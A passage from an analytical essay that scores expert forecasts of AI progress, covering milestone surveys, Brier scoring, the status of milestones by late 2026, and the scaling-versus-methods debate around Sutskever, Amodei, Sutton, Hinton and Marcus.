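Other verdicts were also close. Both graders judged that AI had not outperformed professional testers on all Atari games, although DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human benchmark on 57 of them in 2020. Researchers usually test only those 57, which are a fraction of the Atari games ever released. Alexander's tables also differ from each other, since a later one drops speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video.

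Alexander's admiration ended after the second survey. In summer 2022, Grace's team asked a new group, chosen in the same way, the same questions in the same words, and 17% answered. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. Nine milestones on Alexander's later list had happened by mid-2023, all before the 2022 panel's median dates. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

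Some of the milestones had already been met when the panel answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed a trick, since people don't expect a survey to ask about the past as if it were the future. That explanation doesn't cover ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the panel expected the milestones to be met barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

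Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible problem, rather than forecasting a date. He cites Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put powerful AI about 30 years away. If people think this way, the expected date moves a year later for every year that passes. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected if forecasters held to fixed dates and the six expected under Platt's Law.

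The published medians suggest that respondents partly favored round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years away. Eight of the original 15 had moved from ten years to five, which is close to the four years that someone who still expected 2026 would have given. For other tasks, the number of years did not change. The median for sorting very long lists was five years in both surveys, although a program had already done it by 2022.

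The 2022 panel was not worse than the first on every question, because it did better on mathematics. It moved the forecast date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard university contest, from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

The forecasts of human-level AI don't follow Platt's Law either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey that went back to some of the original respondents and gave an even-odds date of 2060. The 2022 survey gave the same date. The date had therefore barely changed over six years, while the time remaining shrank. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which the date moved up to 2047. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors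 in it had very similar opinions to the rest. The date for full automation of labour was still 2116, so the contradiction between the two questions had hardly shrunk in seven years.

### Where the milestones stand in late 2026

Levermore hoped that another five years would settle more of the forecasts. After less than four, the experts' median date has passed for 28 of the 32. Only deciphering a newly discovered language, the Putnam, publishable theorems and the bestselling novel had later medians. (Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts put only 20 within ten years, since people gave later dates when asked for probabilities.)

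The milestones below are the ones whose status has changed most since 2023, or has been most in dispute.

| Milestone | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Met |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose them | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Probably met |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Unsettled |
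| Song that passes for new Taylor Swift | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Unsettled |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2018 | 2021–22 | 2026 | Not shown |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Met |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Not shown |

The Putnam result is the clearest. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AI prover solved all twelve problems from the December 6, 2025 contest with proofs in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. It received the problems as each half of the contest began. A second team later solved all twelve with general-purpose language models. The best human score was 110 out of 120, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. The survey allowed a lab a whole year to match the best humans, so all twelve solutions count, though the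 eight finished in time arguably would not match that score under exam conditions. The milestone was therefore met more than five years before the date by which the experts gave it even a 10% chance.

Publishable theorems are harder to score, because the full description requires a machine to prove them routinely and autonomously, and to think of the theorems itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is publishable, but Alpöge steered the work and Riemann had supplied the statement. Finding a new theorem worth proving is surely easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis was, and a leading lab could very probably automate the whole process within a year if it tried. "Probably met" is therefore a fair score on the survey's definition.

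Some of the criteria are awkward to apply, including those for songs. Services such as Suno turn a typed request into a finished recording, which was the technical part of the chart milestone. But chart position also depends on fame and promotion, so a good enough song might never chart. The Taylor Swift milestone requires a listening test with experienced fans, which companies have good legal reasons not to run.

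Robots have done better at running than at folding laundry. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human record. At that average pace 5 km takes about 12 minutes, which is faster than anyone has run it. The experts' median date for a robot to beat humans over that distance was mid-2026. Several companies showed robots folding clothes in 2024 and 2025, but the robots were much slower than a shop assistant, and there seems to have been no convincing trial against shop staff since.

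No one has shown an AI meeting the Angry Birds milestone, mainly, it seems, because no leading lab has seriously tried. Models that can play Slay the Spire by clicking on a screen could probably learn to play Angry Birds, so the milestone may well be feasible.

The two largest errors in the table receive the same Brier penalty. The experts gave publishable theorems a 10% chance by 2026, so the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the milestone is met. They gave Angry Birds a 90% chance by 2022, so the penalty is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it was not feasible by then. The score doesn't reflect that one probability was too low and the other too high, or that the theorem error is about forty years and concerns a much more important capability than playing a mobile game.

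The second penalty also depends on the cut-off date. Levermore's cut-off fell half a year before the experts' 90% date for Angry Birds, so he scored it at 50% and gave it a penalty of 0.25. A cut-off six months later would have raised the total score from 0.21 to 0.24, with every verdict unchanged.

His method can be applied again at ten years. By then, 19 of the milestones had a forecast probability of 50%. Each of these scores 0.25 whether or not it has happened, so there is no need to decide whether the song and LEGO milestones have been met. Nine others had reached 90%: phone banking, grouping unfamiliar images, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, laundry, sorting, factual questions and poker. The remaining four were at 10% or lower.

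A strict reading counts only what somebody has publicly shown in full. By that standard, four of those nine have been met (images, sorting, factual questions and poker), and only the Putnam has been met among the other four. The score is 0.30, clearly worse than saying 50% to everything. On a lenient reading, phone banking, the three game milestones and publishable theorems also count as feasible, which leaves laundry as the only failure among the nine. The score is 0.23, slightly better than saying 50% to everything. The lenient reading is closer to the survey's question, but it relies on guesses about things that nobody has tried. If the bestselling novel or the unknown language turned out to be feasible too, each would raise the score by 0.025.

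In either case, the forecasts look worse than they did in 2023. Levermore's total was right partly because language tasks that came early offset game tasks that came late, and by 2026 the experts had become much more confident about the games.

### Language and mathematics against games and robots

Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The six milestones that had been reached despite a rounded forecast of only 10% support this. Four involved language or code: writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining moves in a game. The other two were transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video.

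Mathematics is now the clearest example of the pattern. The experts' median dates were 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for theorems. These forecasts were off by many more years than any others on the list.

The rest of the pattern is weaker. Some language milestones were late too. The experts gave even odds to competent translation by 2023 and to phone banking by 2022, and both graders still counted these as unmet in 2023. The running robot was on time. The games came late partly because labs lost interest, so the results reflect what labs chose to attempt as well as what they could do. Once DeepMind had beaten professionals at StarCraft II, it had little to gain from competing again under stricter conditions, and by 2022 the money and the best researchers were going to language models.

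The 32 milestones are also not independent tests, because a single advance can meet several of them. Large language models account for most of the early language results, and ChatGPT alone met five milestones in a day. If language models had arrived three years later, the same forecasts would have looked far too optimistic. A fairer count of independent surprises might be four or five, which is too few to judge anyone's calibration well.

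### Smaller records from the same years

Few individuals published probabilities in advance and then scored their own forecasts. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did both. In January 2017 he posted a list of forecasts with confidence levels, most of them about that year. A year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, which he called "slightly better than chance but not great".

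Of the eleven forecasts that could be settled, seven came true. The forecaster's average stated confidence was 70% and his success rate was 64%, so he was slightly overconfident, though the sample is small. His calculation also includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without it, his score is 0.21. A thirteenth forecast gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, so it would score 0.25 whether or not it came true. DeepMind's program beat two professionals in December 2018, in matches that the company announced in January 2019.

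Brundage overestimated progress in all four misses. He had expected speech recognition to be essentially solved, research on transferring skills between tasks to produce impressive results, an AI system to reach a superhuman score at the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and deep learning to finish high in a StarCraft tournament. He blamed some of these errors on trusting a few optimistic experts and on confusing a fashionable research area with a productive one. He also pointed out that several of his forecasts had no upper limit, so faster progress than he expected could not have made them wrong.

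He made his best forecasts by extending trend lines. He plotted past Atari scores, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester, and gave an 80% probability that the median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017. Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best median with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, thought the record score partly reflected the resources available to researchers. That was a reason to discount the result in 2018, but after GPT-3 it looks more like an early sign of later progress, much of which came from extra computing power.

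Alexander made a similar list for a longer period. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) contains his predictions from February 2018, all to be graded on February 15, 2023. When that date came, a reader posted *Five More Years* on the forum The Motte, crediting him with several correct political predictions but judging his technological ones too optimistic, especially on space travel and self-driving cars. Alexander had also put an 80% probability on missing the most important trend of the five years. ChatGPT, released eleven weeks before the grading date, is one candidate for that trend, and the COVID-19 pandemic is another.

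The best-known forecasts for AGI itself are those that the writer Martin Ford collected between February and August 2018 for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). He interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined and 16 answered anonymously. The other two answered on the record, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil saying 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks saying 2200. The 18 answers averaged about 2099. Brooks later wondered whether he had skewed the average, but leaving him out lowers it by only about six years.

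The guesses, like those in the milestone surveys, tend to fall at round distances from the present. Thirteen of the 18 were a whole number of decades from 2018, including three at exactly 50 years and three at exactly 100. People who derived a date from a model of progress would not land on round numbers so often. *How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala, had already examined 95 predictions of AI's arrival and found that the experts contradicted each other.

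None of Ford's dates has passed. If AGI has already arrived, as some people now say, all 18 forecasters gave it less than an even chance of coming so soon. That would be a bad result for the group, but it would be one shared surprise rather than 18 separate failures.

### Why the milestones say little about the paradigm

The researchers of 2016–2019 were arguing about method, which none of these scores measures. Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be feasible and left open how a machine would do it. A respondent who said 2026 for producing Python code gets the same credit whether they expected a clever symbolic program or a giant text predictor to do it. Grace and colleagues came closest to the question of method when they asked how much inputs such as better hardware affected the speed of research.

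Poker is the clearest example. The experts' best result in Levermore's scoring was a 90% forecast about poker that came true, but the poker program Pluribus used no neural network. It worked out a strategy by playing against itself and then searched ahead during each hand, so someone who doubted deep learning in 2016 could still have forecast poker correctly.

Nobody can compare the dates that believers and doubters in deep learning gave in Ford's interviews, because 16 of the 18 guesses are anonymous. Ford deliberately interviewed both groups for his book, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had done most to develop deep learning, and Marcus and others who considered it one tool among several. If the believers had named much earlier dates than the doubters, that would at least have shown that views about method affected views about timing.

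Brundage's StarCraft forecast is the clearest of the settled forecasts about method. He gave a 60% chance that at least one of the top three programs in the 2017 tournament would use deep learning. The best program that used it came fourth, so he marked himself wrong, with a squared error of 0.36. By the end of 2018, a deep learning system was beating professionals.

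## Scoring those who expected deep learning to be enough

The people who expected deep learning to lead to AGI left almost no predictions that can be given a Brier score. Their views are recorded in lectures, blog posts and an internal memo, which admirers now cite as proof of foresight. This material mixes predictions about the means (that trained neural networks would get to AGI), the route (which kind of training would take them there) and the date. The camp did much better on the means than on the route, so a single grade would be misleading.

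### Five statements and what they claimed

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director, described his expectations most fully in a guest lecture at MIT. A blogger's notes on the lecture, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, give the date as February 1, 2018, and a transcript is online under the same name. Sutskever was close to certain that neural networks would be the means, saying that whatever one wants to do, "the answer is going to be a neural network". When a listener pointed out that the brain doesn't seem to use backpropagation, he replied that the method would stay "till the very end", and that people would build systems beyond human level before they understood the brain. His former teacher Geoffrey Hinton had recently begun to have doubts about backpropagation.

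But Sutskever also told the audience that "some fundamental things" were missing from the field's understanding of deep learning. His example was that engineers freeze a network after training it, although it can learn only during training. So he expected deep learning to reach AGI after researchers had improved it, and did not claim that scale alone would be enough.

Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reports a November 2018 keynote in which he said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He gave no year or probability. Around that time, he was interviewed for *Episode 85* of the podcast Voices in AI and said of computers as smart as people in every way that "we don't know when it's going to happen".

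OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) does not claim that deep learning is enough, although it has a reputation as the manifesto of the scaling camp. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was a 300,000-fold increase, whereas the two-year doubling of Moore's law would have given a sevenfold one. The post names three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and computing power) and concentrates on the third because it is the easiest to measure. It also warns that massive computation sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

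The post's forecast is that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. The trend soon broke. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's chart, dates from October 2017 and used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one of these is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). At OpenAI's rate of roughly ten times a year, the largest run of May 2020 should have used about 400 times as much. GPT-3, the largest neural network anyone had trained by then, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because OpenAI had hedged it so heavily. But the abilities that impressed people in 2020 came from far less computation than the chart implied.

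The best-known private document is a memo by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and now runs Anthropic. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei says the memo was called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He recalls arguing that clever techniques don't matter very much and that about seven things do. The first four are raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that works at any scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward. The last two concern numerical stability.

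The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei says that he has held the hypothesis since 2017, and that Richard Sutton's similar essay of March 2019 came "a couple years later". But he also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he dated his group's recognition of scaling laws to 2019 and 2020. These recollections are consistent if he had a hunch in 2017 and good evidence two years later. But a description given eight years afterwards can't replace a dated text, so the memo counts as unsupported. If his account is accurate, he asserted the same-paradigm reading in the memo and left unusually little room for new methods. He recalls his confidence in 2019 as "a 50/50 thing".

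Shane Legg's forecast has numbers, but it is older than the others. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, so he presumably held that view in between. Legg made the forecast before the 2012 ImageNet result. He based it on the growth of computing power and expected neuroscience to supply the missing algorithms, so he wasn't claiming that deep learning would be enough.

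Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that "general methods that leverage computation" eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He named two such general methods, search and learning, and the chess programs in his first example used search without a neural network. His argument gave no date and would hold up just as well if another general method replaced deep learning.

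Only two of these five famous statements are predictions that deep learning will be enough, and both are predictions in the same-paradigm sense. Paul Christiano's 2016 idea of "prosaic AGI" was similar, but he claimed only that it might happen. The bolder version mostly came later. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes a "radical theory", held by a few pioneers, that intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale. Readers who know that essay tend to think they see its thesis in the 2018 texts, but it is mostly absent from them.

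### Games before text

Text prediction came up in the MIT lecture only because somebody asked. The prepared part was about reinforcement learning. In one project, a system learned in simulation to push a puck to a target and then did it with a real robot. Its trainers had varied the simulated friction and weights so much that it learned to work out the physics as it went along. In another, two simulated humanoids in a ring learned to stand, balance and wrestle, because the only way to earn a reward was to push the other out.

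Sutskever was most excited about self-play, in which copies of a system compete with each other. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, and more computing power means more games to learn from, so self-play can "turn compute into data". OpenAI's program for one-on-one Dota 2 had gone from random play to beating the world champion in about five months. Sutskever thought the human brain had grown because early humans competed for standing in the tribe. If self-play worked out, he expected a society of agents to develop language, trade, politics and a justice system. In what he called a speculative digression, he added that if general intelligence could emerge in such a society, and if competence rose there as fast as it had in Dota, the rise would be very fast.

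Nearly the reverse happened. In that scheme, agents invent language under the pressure of competition, but companies first trained networks on an enormous amount of existing human writing. They added large-scale reinforcement learning only afterwards, mostly for mathematics and code.

The rest of the record from before mid-2018 has the same emphasis. *Meta Learning and Self Play*, Sutskever's abstract for another version of the talk, mentions simulated robotics and self-play but not text. In OpenAI's analysis of computing power, the two largest entries are programs for board games. The largest language system, a Google translation program, used an estimated 79 petaflop/s-days, less than a twentieth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Amodei remembers robotics, Dota and separate research on reasoning as the active projects of the time, and says his memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in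 particular".

Someone who had read everything the camp published in 2017 would have guessed that the first AGI would learn by playing games. The notable exception to this focus on games came in April 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that a single unit inside it had come to track whether a review was favourable. GPT-1 grew out of that line of work.

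Sutskever deserves credit for his answer to the question about language. When the questioner called the state of text generation "pretty abysmal", Sutskever agreed that it was far from great, but said that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". GPT-3 proved him right two years later. He also expected a boost from doing more inference and more training at the time of use. His prediction about inference fits the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, which improve by computing for longer before they answer. Training at the time of use has not become normal practice, as far as is publicly known.

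The work on reinforcement learning also proved useful. Labs now use it heavily, and people who had spent years on Dota knew how to run it at scale. But they had expected reinforcement learning to come first and to supply the general knowledge that instead came from text.

### The dates, and the radiologists

Sutskever's remark of November 2018 can't be scored as a date, because "near term" has no deadline. But he also claimed that AGI in the near term was a "serious possibility", which many people denied. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay on the website of an organisation concerned with large-scale future suffering, describes the predominant opinion among researchers as a confident dismissal of short timelines, "to the point of not even seriously engaging with it". Eight years on, with OpenAI's president saying that AGI has arrived, Sutskever's claim looks much better than the dismissals.

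Interpolating between Legg's figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025. If a consensus eventually forms that AGI arrived about now, Legg will have given that outcome about four times the probability the survey did, with five years less information. The survey's definition was stricter because it included physical work, so the true ratio is probably smaller. If nothing generally accepted as AGI exists by the end of 2028, Legg will have given a 50% chance to something that didn't happen, which is not a serious failure.

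Hinton made the camp's worst prediction about timing. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although it might take ten.

Hinton's advice was wrong, and a country that had followed it would now be short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that it had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

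Job numbers can't test Hinton's prediction about ability. Software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them, because radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, decide which scans to do and carry legal responsibility. Cheaper reading may also lead hospitals to order more scans. The five-year prediction failed, because by November 2021 nobody had shown software outperforming radiologists across the ordinary range of images. The ten-year deadline passed only last month, and scoring that version on image reading alone would take a broad trial of current models. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

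Still, Hinton's remark is a useful corrective. He had more reason than almost anyone to trust deep learning, and he was right to trust it, but that didn't help him predict what would happen in a hospital.

### More computing power or better methods

Separating the two optimistic readings requires knowing what drove progress after 2019. If much of it came from better designs and training methods, the designs of 2016–2019 would have needed far more computing power than anyone had to achieve the same progress, and the scale-alone reading fails as a practical forecast even if it is true in principle. The same-paradigm reading predicts such improvements, as long as the result is still a trained neural network.

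Estimates of how much the methods improved vary enormously. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues placed models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale of ability. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold each year. If that rate had held from 2019 to 2026, matching a model of today with 2019 methods would take about 280,000 times as much computation.

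Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much smaller figure by experiment. They took the published model recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

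This result is the most favorable to scale alone, because it suggests that the old designs were not so bad and mainly needed better text. It also fits the third item on Amodei's list, the quality and breadth of data, although filtering a collection carefully is different from simply adding more data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that small experiments can mislead here because many improvements do little in small models and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design that runs only part of the network for each word saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Their figure of 3.7 is therefore probably too low for the models that matter, though nobody outside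 the labs can say by how much. The sixfold figure counts everything other than training computation that raises test scores, including reinforcement learning.

The labs have lately published some evidence of their own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so he has no obvious reason to play down scale. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

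10^26 operations is still about 300 times what GPT-3 used, so computing power clearly mattered too. But if the prediction is read as saying that scale alone is enough, GPT-3's recipe with 300 times the computation should match the Claude models of 2026. Nobody has run that experiment, and the closest thing to it is a comparison among OpenAI's models that Kaplan uses to make a different point.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several models' loss beside their scores on an index of general capability.

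| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much bigger text predictor, predicted text considerably better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. With o1, OpenAI added reinforcement learning on long reasoning and gained 15.5 points with no change in loss. The o3 model gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. The models differ in other ways, so this is not a clean experiment. But scaling did improve scores, as its supporters said it would, and a new way of training the same kind of network improved them more.

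The timing of AI progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress and attributes it to reasoning models. On its own index, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before.

The evidence became harder to interpret in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. In it, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Few if any leaders of top labs now publicly take a position closer to the earlier belief in scaling.

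Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with a colleague for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling laws of 2020, the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the remaining loss, and each reduction is smaller than the last. With steady growth in computing power, the decline should therefore have slowed, but it sped up.

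One explanation for the jump is that OpenAI found much better methods, perhaps with AI's help. gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it applied the research accumulated over that time all at once, along with a lot of computing power it had been unable to use. This seems at least as likely, and it would make the jump partly a delayed result of scale. Under either explanation, the improvement happened inside an ordinary trained network, so it supports the same-paradigm reading but is only weak evidence about the other reading.

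Scale and methods also can't be fully separated, because labs need computing power to find better methods. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. People who said in 2018 that it would be decisive were therefore more right than the efficiency estimates suggest, though the mechanism was different.

Both readings remain open, but the evidence favours the same-paradigm reading and counts against the scale-alone reading. The verdicts on the individual statements are as follows.

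| Statement | Means | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2018 | Open, with evidence in favour | Open, with evidence against, on self-play; right on bigger text models | Unscorable |
| OpenAI, May 2018 | Made no claim about AGI | None given | Unscorable |
| Amodei's memo, 2017 or 2018 | Unsupported | Unsupported | None given |
| Legg, 2011 | Unscorable | Open, with evidence against, on neuroscience | Open until the end of 2028 |
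| Sutton, 2019 | Open, with evidence in favour | None given | None given |

### Dissent from inside the camp

Sutton might not accept the favourable verdict in the last row. In September 2025 he told Patel that large language models were a dead end. In his view they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback on whether they were right. He thought a real learner would find out from the consequences of its own actions. He allowed that language models use massive computation, but they also absorb a vast amount of human knowledge, which his essay warned against. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

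Patel later put a version of this objection to Amodei, arguing that if a system had the core of human learning, companies wouldn't have to spend billions on special training environments to teach it to use Excel. Amodei granted that there is "a genuine puzzle here", since models need trillions of words and people don't, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He compared training to something between evolution and a human lifetime of learning, because a model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a baby's brain.

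Later events count against the claim that language models are a "dead end". Claude, a language model, supplied much of the mathematics in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Companies now also train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is a kind of learning from consequences. None of this answers Sutton's narrower complaint that these systems need far more training than a person does. Sutton also didn't mean *The Bitter Lesson* as a prediction of ChatGPT and doesn't think ChatGPT bears it out, which is a reason for caution in citing it as one.

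Sutskever's dissent got more attention because he had done so much to make scaling happen. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, he told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem. He did not believe that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform what the models could do. Many readers took this as an admission that deep learning had reached its limits.

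Sutskever told his MIT audience in 2018 that fundamental things were missing, though he still expected to find them within neural networks. The 2026 figures contradict the common belief that pretraining had plateaued. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's losses as the first hard evidence from a closed lab that it hasn't. But if the improvement came mainly from two years of research, it came much as Sutskever said further progress would.

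### Whether the believers were lucky

Gwern thinks nearly everyone got the timing of deep learning wrong, including those who believed in it. Legg is the main exception, though even he was wrong about the importance of neuroscience. Gwern doesn't claim to have done better. In 2020 Gwern had taken the results of several large models as a sign that the gains were tailing off, and thought it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its results stayed on the predicted curve.

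Gwern's draft *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, from around 2019, asks of those who had ignored neural networks, "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" It argues that while computers are weak, researchers can always get better results by building in some knowledge of the problem. The most general method therefore looks the worst for decades, and nobody funds the work that would show what it can do at scale. Its supporters can't prove their case "until it's too late and everyone has retired". Then hardware becomes so cheap that a single graphics card is enough, and the results seem to come from nowhere.

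If that is right, a sceptic in 2005 was being reasonable, and the early believers are hard to tell apart from people who guessed well. Small groups were always convinced that their own method was the key to intelligence. One of them was likely to end up closest to the truth, and people remember that group but forget the others.

This objection is strong against the statements of 2016–2018. Sutskever's confidence rested largely on progress in games, which turned out not to be the way forward. He was right about deep learning partly because his claim was broad enough to hold even though he was wrong about the route. His underlying reason was sound, since one simple training method kept working on problems where people had expected it to fail. But one success is not enough to show that such a judgement reflects skill.

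The objection is much weaker from 2019 on. When OpenAI hypothesised that GPT-2's performance would keep rising with more data and computing power, the outcome was uncertain, and even Gwern, a sympathetic and well-informed observer, expected the gains to slow. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars testing the hypothesis. It was a risky prediction about a specific quantity, and it succeeded, though it was about text models rather than AGI.

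Some of the believers also worked on the systems that tested their predictions. Sutskever and Amodei helped run the company that trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Amodei later founded another. Their belief determined how soon someone found out whether the loss would fall, though not whether it did. A less convinced group might have taken years longer. Gwern, who had just been persuaded by GPT-3, thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Within three years, Google, Microsoft, Meta and many new companies were in an arms race.

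## Scoring those who said deep learning needed symbols or would be replaced

The critics of deep learning are easier to score than its believers because they named things networks could not do, which anyone can now test on a current model. The best-known critics in 2016–2019 were Marcus, Brooks, the Google engineer François Chollet and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. None of the four clearly predicted that something else would replace deep learning, although Brooks seemed to. They mostly defended some version of the hybrid reading, that AGI needs separate non-neural parts as well as networks.

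### Marcus's ten concerns

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) set out ten concerns and concluded that the method "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. The paper came out in January, seven months after the transformer, which he didn't mention. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". The concerns were mostly fair descriptions of the systems of the time, and no later system can make those descriptions wrong. But Marcus also used them to argue that AGI would need other techniques, so it matters how many still apply.

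| Concern | One of Marcus's examples | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People learn from one definition that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Reduced |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | A program that played Breakout failed when testers moved the paddle | Reduced |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Clauses inside other clauses | Resolved |
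| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" against "John promised to leave Mary" | Resolved |
| Is not transparent | Millions of parameters with no meaning that a person can read | Standing |
| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Resolved |
| Can't tell causation from correlation | Taller children know more words | Reduced |
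| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Reduced |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Standing |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees about unfamiliar data | Reduced |

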